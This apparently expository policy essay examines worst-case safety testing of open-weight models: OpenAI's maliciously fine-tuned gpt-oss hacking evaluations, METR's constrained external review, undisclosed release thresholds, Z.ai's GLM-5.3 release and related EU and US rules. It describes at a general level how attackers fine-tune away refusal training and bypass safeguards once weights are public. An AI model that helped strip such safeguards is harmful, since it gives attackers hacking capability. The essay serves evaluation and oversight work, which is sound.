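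The easiest evidence to collect is a better set of scores. A developer could give its own model and the best open models of the past two years the same attack training, then run them all on the same challenges. It could report its model's lead over the current best open model and over the best one from two years earlier. Under the assumptions of OpenAI's test, this could cost up to seven figures per model, though a test with a smaller training budget would still be informative. Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations do not yet systematically compare models with existing ones.

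## Who sets the threshold and who checks the test?

A developer usually picks the risk standard, marginal or absolute, runs the test and decides what the result means. OpenAI did all of this for gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that decisions to publish weights rest "solely on the judgment of their developers". They describe OpenAI's test as tied to internal rules and a changing standard, with no outside oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

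OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on its method before release, so the complaint about oversight is slightly too strong. But the outsiders could check only part of the method, as METR explained in October 2025.

### What METR reviewed

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. Its passage on OpenAI's thresholds had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers such drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's account of its thresholds changed before publication.

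OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. A proposal had to improve elicitation or add an evaluation, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. This is a reasonable rule for a company close to a launch, but it excludes the slowest and most expensive improvements. For example, hiring experts to write realistic hacking exercises would probably have taken longer.

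METR gave its advice before seeing any results for gpt-oss. OpenAI had sent METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The reviewers then had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b afterwards, so the advice came early enough to change the experiment. But METR checked the outcome by reading the published paper, and it does not report running the tuned model itself.

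METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional evaluations, one on mitigation and three requests for information. Most of the six it labelled urgent concerned biology, and three of them mentioned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Only one urgent recommendation named hacking, in which METR asked for charts showing how scores in both biology and hacking rise as the model gets more computing power to work on each task. Two others, on the attacker's assumed resources and on refusal rates, applied to both subjects. METR did not publish its 11 less urgent recommendations, so outsiders cannot see how many concerned hacking.

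OpenAI and METR also describe the follow-up differently. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI added the charts for both biology and hacking evaluations. METR found them for one evaluation, though it still counted the recommendation as implemented. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The ninth may be METR's urgent request for clear criteria for a High rating, which METR considered only partly addressed.

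METR may instead have misread the model card. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Daniel Kang. It says it acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers added only five, too few to account for the at least six urgent recommendations that METR had not marked urgent. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations that one reviewer marked urgent and another did not. A public list of every recommendation, with its author and OpenAI's answer, would settle the matter.

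METR says that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. This omission is serious for hacking, because Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 shows how much a well-funded developer can improve an existing model.

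Other reviewers have had more access. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and interviewed key employees. That was a different kind of assessment, but it is evidence that a developer can let outsiders examine reasoning it does not want to publish.

### Thresholds that only OpenAI has seen

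METR's main remaining concern was the line between High and not High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers evaluation results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR mentions no such thresholds for hacking.

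Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before the experiment, so that nobody can change it after seeing the score. Outsiders can verify that it wasn't changed only if someone else holds a copy or the developer published the threshold beforehand.

According to METR, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA. That means o3 was High if a model has to pass most of the evaluations, but not if it has to pass all of them. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a unique safety signal. Without knowing the rule, a reader cannot tell whether keeping ProtocolQA made a High rating more or less likely.

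The choice of baseline can matter just as much. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A developer that chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore choose whether to report that its model beat the experts.

For hacking, OpenAI had no human baseline and published no passing score. It says it compares pass@12 with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, but the framework defines High in words rather than as a score. The tuned gpt-oss failed every cyber range, so almost any sensible rule would probably have placed it below High. An unpublished threshold would matter much more for a model that solved two of the five ranges.

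There are good reasons not to rely on a numerical threshold alone. A model may have memorised the answers to a benchmark, and a developer that adds a better test has to set a new passing score for it. A company could also train a model to score just below a published limit. METR accepts that new benchmarks make fixed thresholds difficult and proposes, as a compromise, that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations. OpenAI could easily have done this, because METR had already signed a confidentiality agreement. Meta has gone further and published a numerical cut-off for its simple hacking challenges.

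### A framework co-written by a developer of open models

The most detailed proposal for testing open-weight models is a framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. Z.ai releases such models itself, and three of the framework's eight listed contributors work there. In it, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release", and to test other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model. They think auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states.

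The framework sorts possible attackers into four tiers:

- Ordinary users run a model as they find it, with published tricks for getting past refusals.
- Skilled developers fine-tune it on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

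OpenAI's simulated attacker falls roughly between the last two tiers.

Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the modified copy for ordinary users to download. So the budget in a worst-case test should reflect the most capable group that might share a modified copy, even if most criminals are much poorer. Meta overlooked this route when it assumed that a malicious user of Code World Model would not be an expert in developing language models.

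The test results and other evidence then place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protections, so the developer should stage the release, limit access to vetted users, or host the model itself. In the red zone, the model has crossed a fixed red line, so the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates it.

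The framework gives developers wide discretion in choosing a zone. The red lines come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment", a phrase also used in OpenAI's policy. This means weighing the model's capability, the likely attackers and the conditions of use against society's ability to absorb harm. Two careful developers could place the same model in different zones, and Tse and colleagues accept that different actors will reach different conclusions.

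Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that keep open release possible. Even so, its staff helped write a standard that requires more evidence than the company has published for GLM-5.3. Under the framework, developers should also retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its post-training or its ability to act as an agent. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 in both ways, so a safety assessment of the older model would not have been enough.

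### Whether any result could have stopped GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave only selected partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing its weights. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company promised to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards in that time, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence allows almost any use or modification.

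Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of model weights. The delay was a change in practice. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, but Wagner's observation does not depend on that relationship.

People could remove or bypass most of the safeguards once the model's weights were published. The safeguards included systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic later largely undid that training. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model.

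Z.ai gave an approximate release date before it had finished its assessments, and it did not say what finding would cancel the release. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports capability scores and the settings used for each test, but no release threshold or fine-tuning test. Z.ai chose not to keep the weights private even though it already knew the scores most likely to count against publication, which put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Kimi K3, a strong open rival, at building exploits.

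The partners could still have found a problem that changed the plan, such as a safeguard that failed completely. The natural response would have been to repair it and publish somewhat later. A maliciously trained copy might have given a stronger reason to stop, but Z.ai has not reported making one. Z.ai may have had a private limit, and announcing a date doesn't prove that a company would ignore bad test results. OpenAI had also planned an open release before it finished testing gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues note that it delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety testing. On the public evidence, no outsider could have predicted which result would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

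Two weeks, or ten business days, is also a short time for worst-case testing. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for changes to a test it had already designed. The delay was more useful as a head start for defenders. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

Accounts also conflict on how GLM-5.3 acquired its skill. Z.ai described it as a by-product of general training, but Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. If Axios is right, the published scores already reflect some capability training and may be closer to a worst case. If the skill was mostly a by-product, an attacker who deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities might make it much more capable. A developer that publishes a model this capable should disclose whether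 it trained the model specifically for this skill.

### What the law requires

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how developers can carry out the evaluations that the European Union's AI Act requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show compliance in another way.

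Signatories to the code must define measurable acceptance criteria in advance and compare their estimated risks with them, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the criteria use risk tiers with safety margins. This goes further than OpenAI did in its answers to METR, but the developer still writes the criteria. The European Commission's AI Office receives each signatory's safety framework, so it can examine criteria that the public may not see in full.

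The code also requires independent external evaluators, unless a developer cannot find a qualified one or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison requires similar benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture. Kris Yotam's wiki notes that developers usually have such information only about their own models or, potentially, about open-weight ones. A developer could therefore use a compliant open-weight model to justify skipping external testing of the next model. If several successive releases used this exemption, small increases in capability could accumulate without any external testing.

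The code gives fine-tuning, better tools and better prompts as examples of elicitation techniques, but it does not require a worst-case fine-tuning test before weights are published. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists phased access among the code's examples of safety measures. The developer starts with registered users of a hosted service and widens access after monitoring goes well. For an open-weight model, the final phase is publishing the weights, after which the developer can no longer monitor the model.

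Tse and colleagues point out that under the code, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk. This would apply to the retraining start-up that METR was not asked to consider, but a criminal group that trained a model in secret would be very unlikely to report itself.

Training gpt-oss-120b took at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a figure that assumes the processors ran at peak speed throughout. The model would exceed the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk only if they averaged at least two-thirds of that speed, and large training runs usually average less. gpt-oss-120b, the only open model with a published worst-case hacking test, therefore probably falls below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

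American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe a particular test or forbid release after a bad result. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it does not require developers to consider how others might modify a model after release.

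New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The main benefit of both laws is that a developer may face penalties for false statements about its thresholds or tests, but this doesn't cover a developer that skips a fine-tuning test it never promised to run.

### What an outsider needs to see

METR's recommendations, the EU code, and the framework by Tse and colleagues overlap enough to suggest what a worst-case test report should contain. The table checks OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss against six requirements. The ratings cover only what OpenAI published, so a requirement can be rated unmet even if the company did the work privately.

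| The report should state | gpt-oss hacking tests |
|---|---|
| The attacker's budget and skills, and what the test itself cost | Partly met: OpenAI described the attacker but left cost estimates for later |
| The training data and how the testers kept it apart from the final test | Met: sources, number and difficulty of the 264 challenges, with professional ones held back |
| How hard the testers tried, with evidence that more effort adds little | Partly met: OpenAI reported several extra methods, but expected scores to keep rising with more attempts |
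| Scores of reference models that received the same training and tools | Not met: o3 had no attack training, and no other open-weight model took the tests |
| A threshold fixed before the test | Not met: no published score marks High in hacking |
| Independent access to the tuned model | Not met for hacking; SecureBio tested a tuned copy in biology |

OpenAI nearly did enough elicitation, but it chose not to apply the stronger scaffold from its hacking tests to every evaluation because it expected little further gain. A chart showing that scores had stopped rising as total effort increased would have been better evidence than that expectation.

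Z.ai handled reference models better, running GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max on ExploitGym with the same scaffold and with time limits adjusted for each model's usual speed. The three models did not receive the same attack training for the comparison, but readers can at least see how an open model compares with others. Z.ai's model card gives no attacker budget or fixed threshold and reports no independent test.

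Independent evaluators can be given either the developer's tuned copy or the original model. Running the tuned copy on private challenges can show whether the reported scores are accurate. SecureBio did this kind of work in biology and found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which had not been maliciously fine-tuned, but worse than o3. For hacking, an outside firm could run such tests on OpenAI's own machines, so that the dangerous copy never left the company. This would not show whether OpenAI had trained the model well. To check that, the evaluator would have to fine-tune the original model, with enough time and computing power to try other methods.

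Anyone can also make that second check after an open-weight model is released. A university or government institute could download gpt-oss-120b, spend a stated budget on training it to hack, and compare the result with OpenAI's. A much higher score would come too late to withdraw the model, but it would show how much OpenAI's method had missed, which OpenAI's own scores cannot show. Other developers could then allow for a similar error when deciding whether to release their next model.
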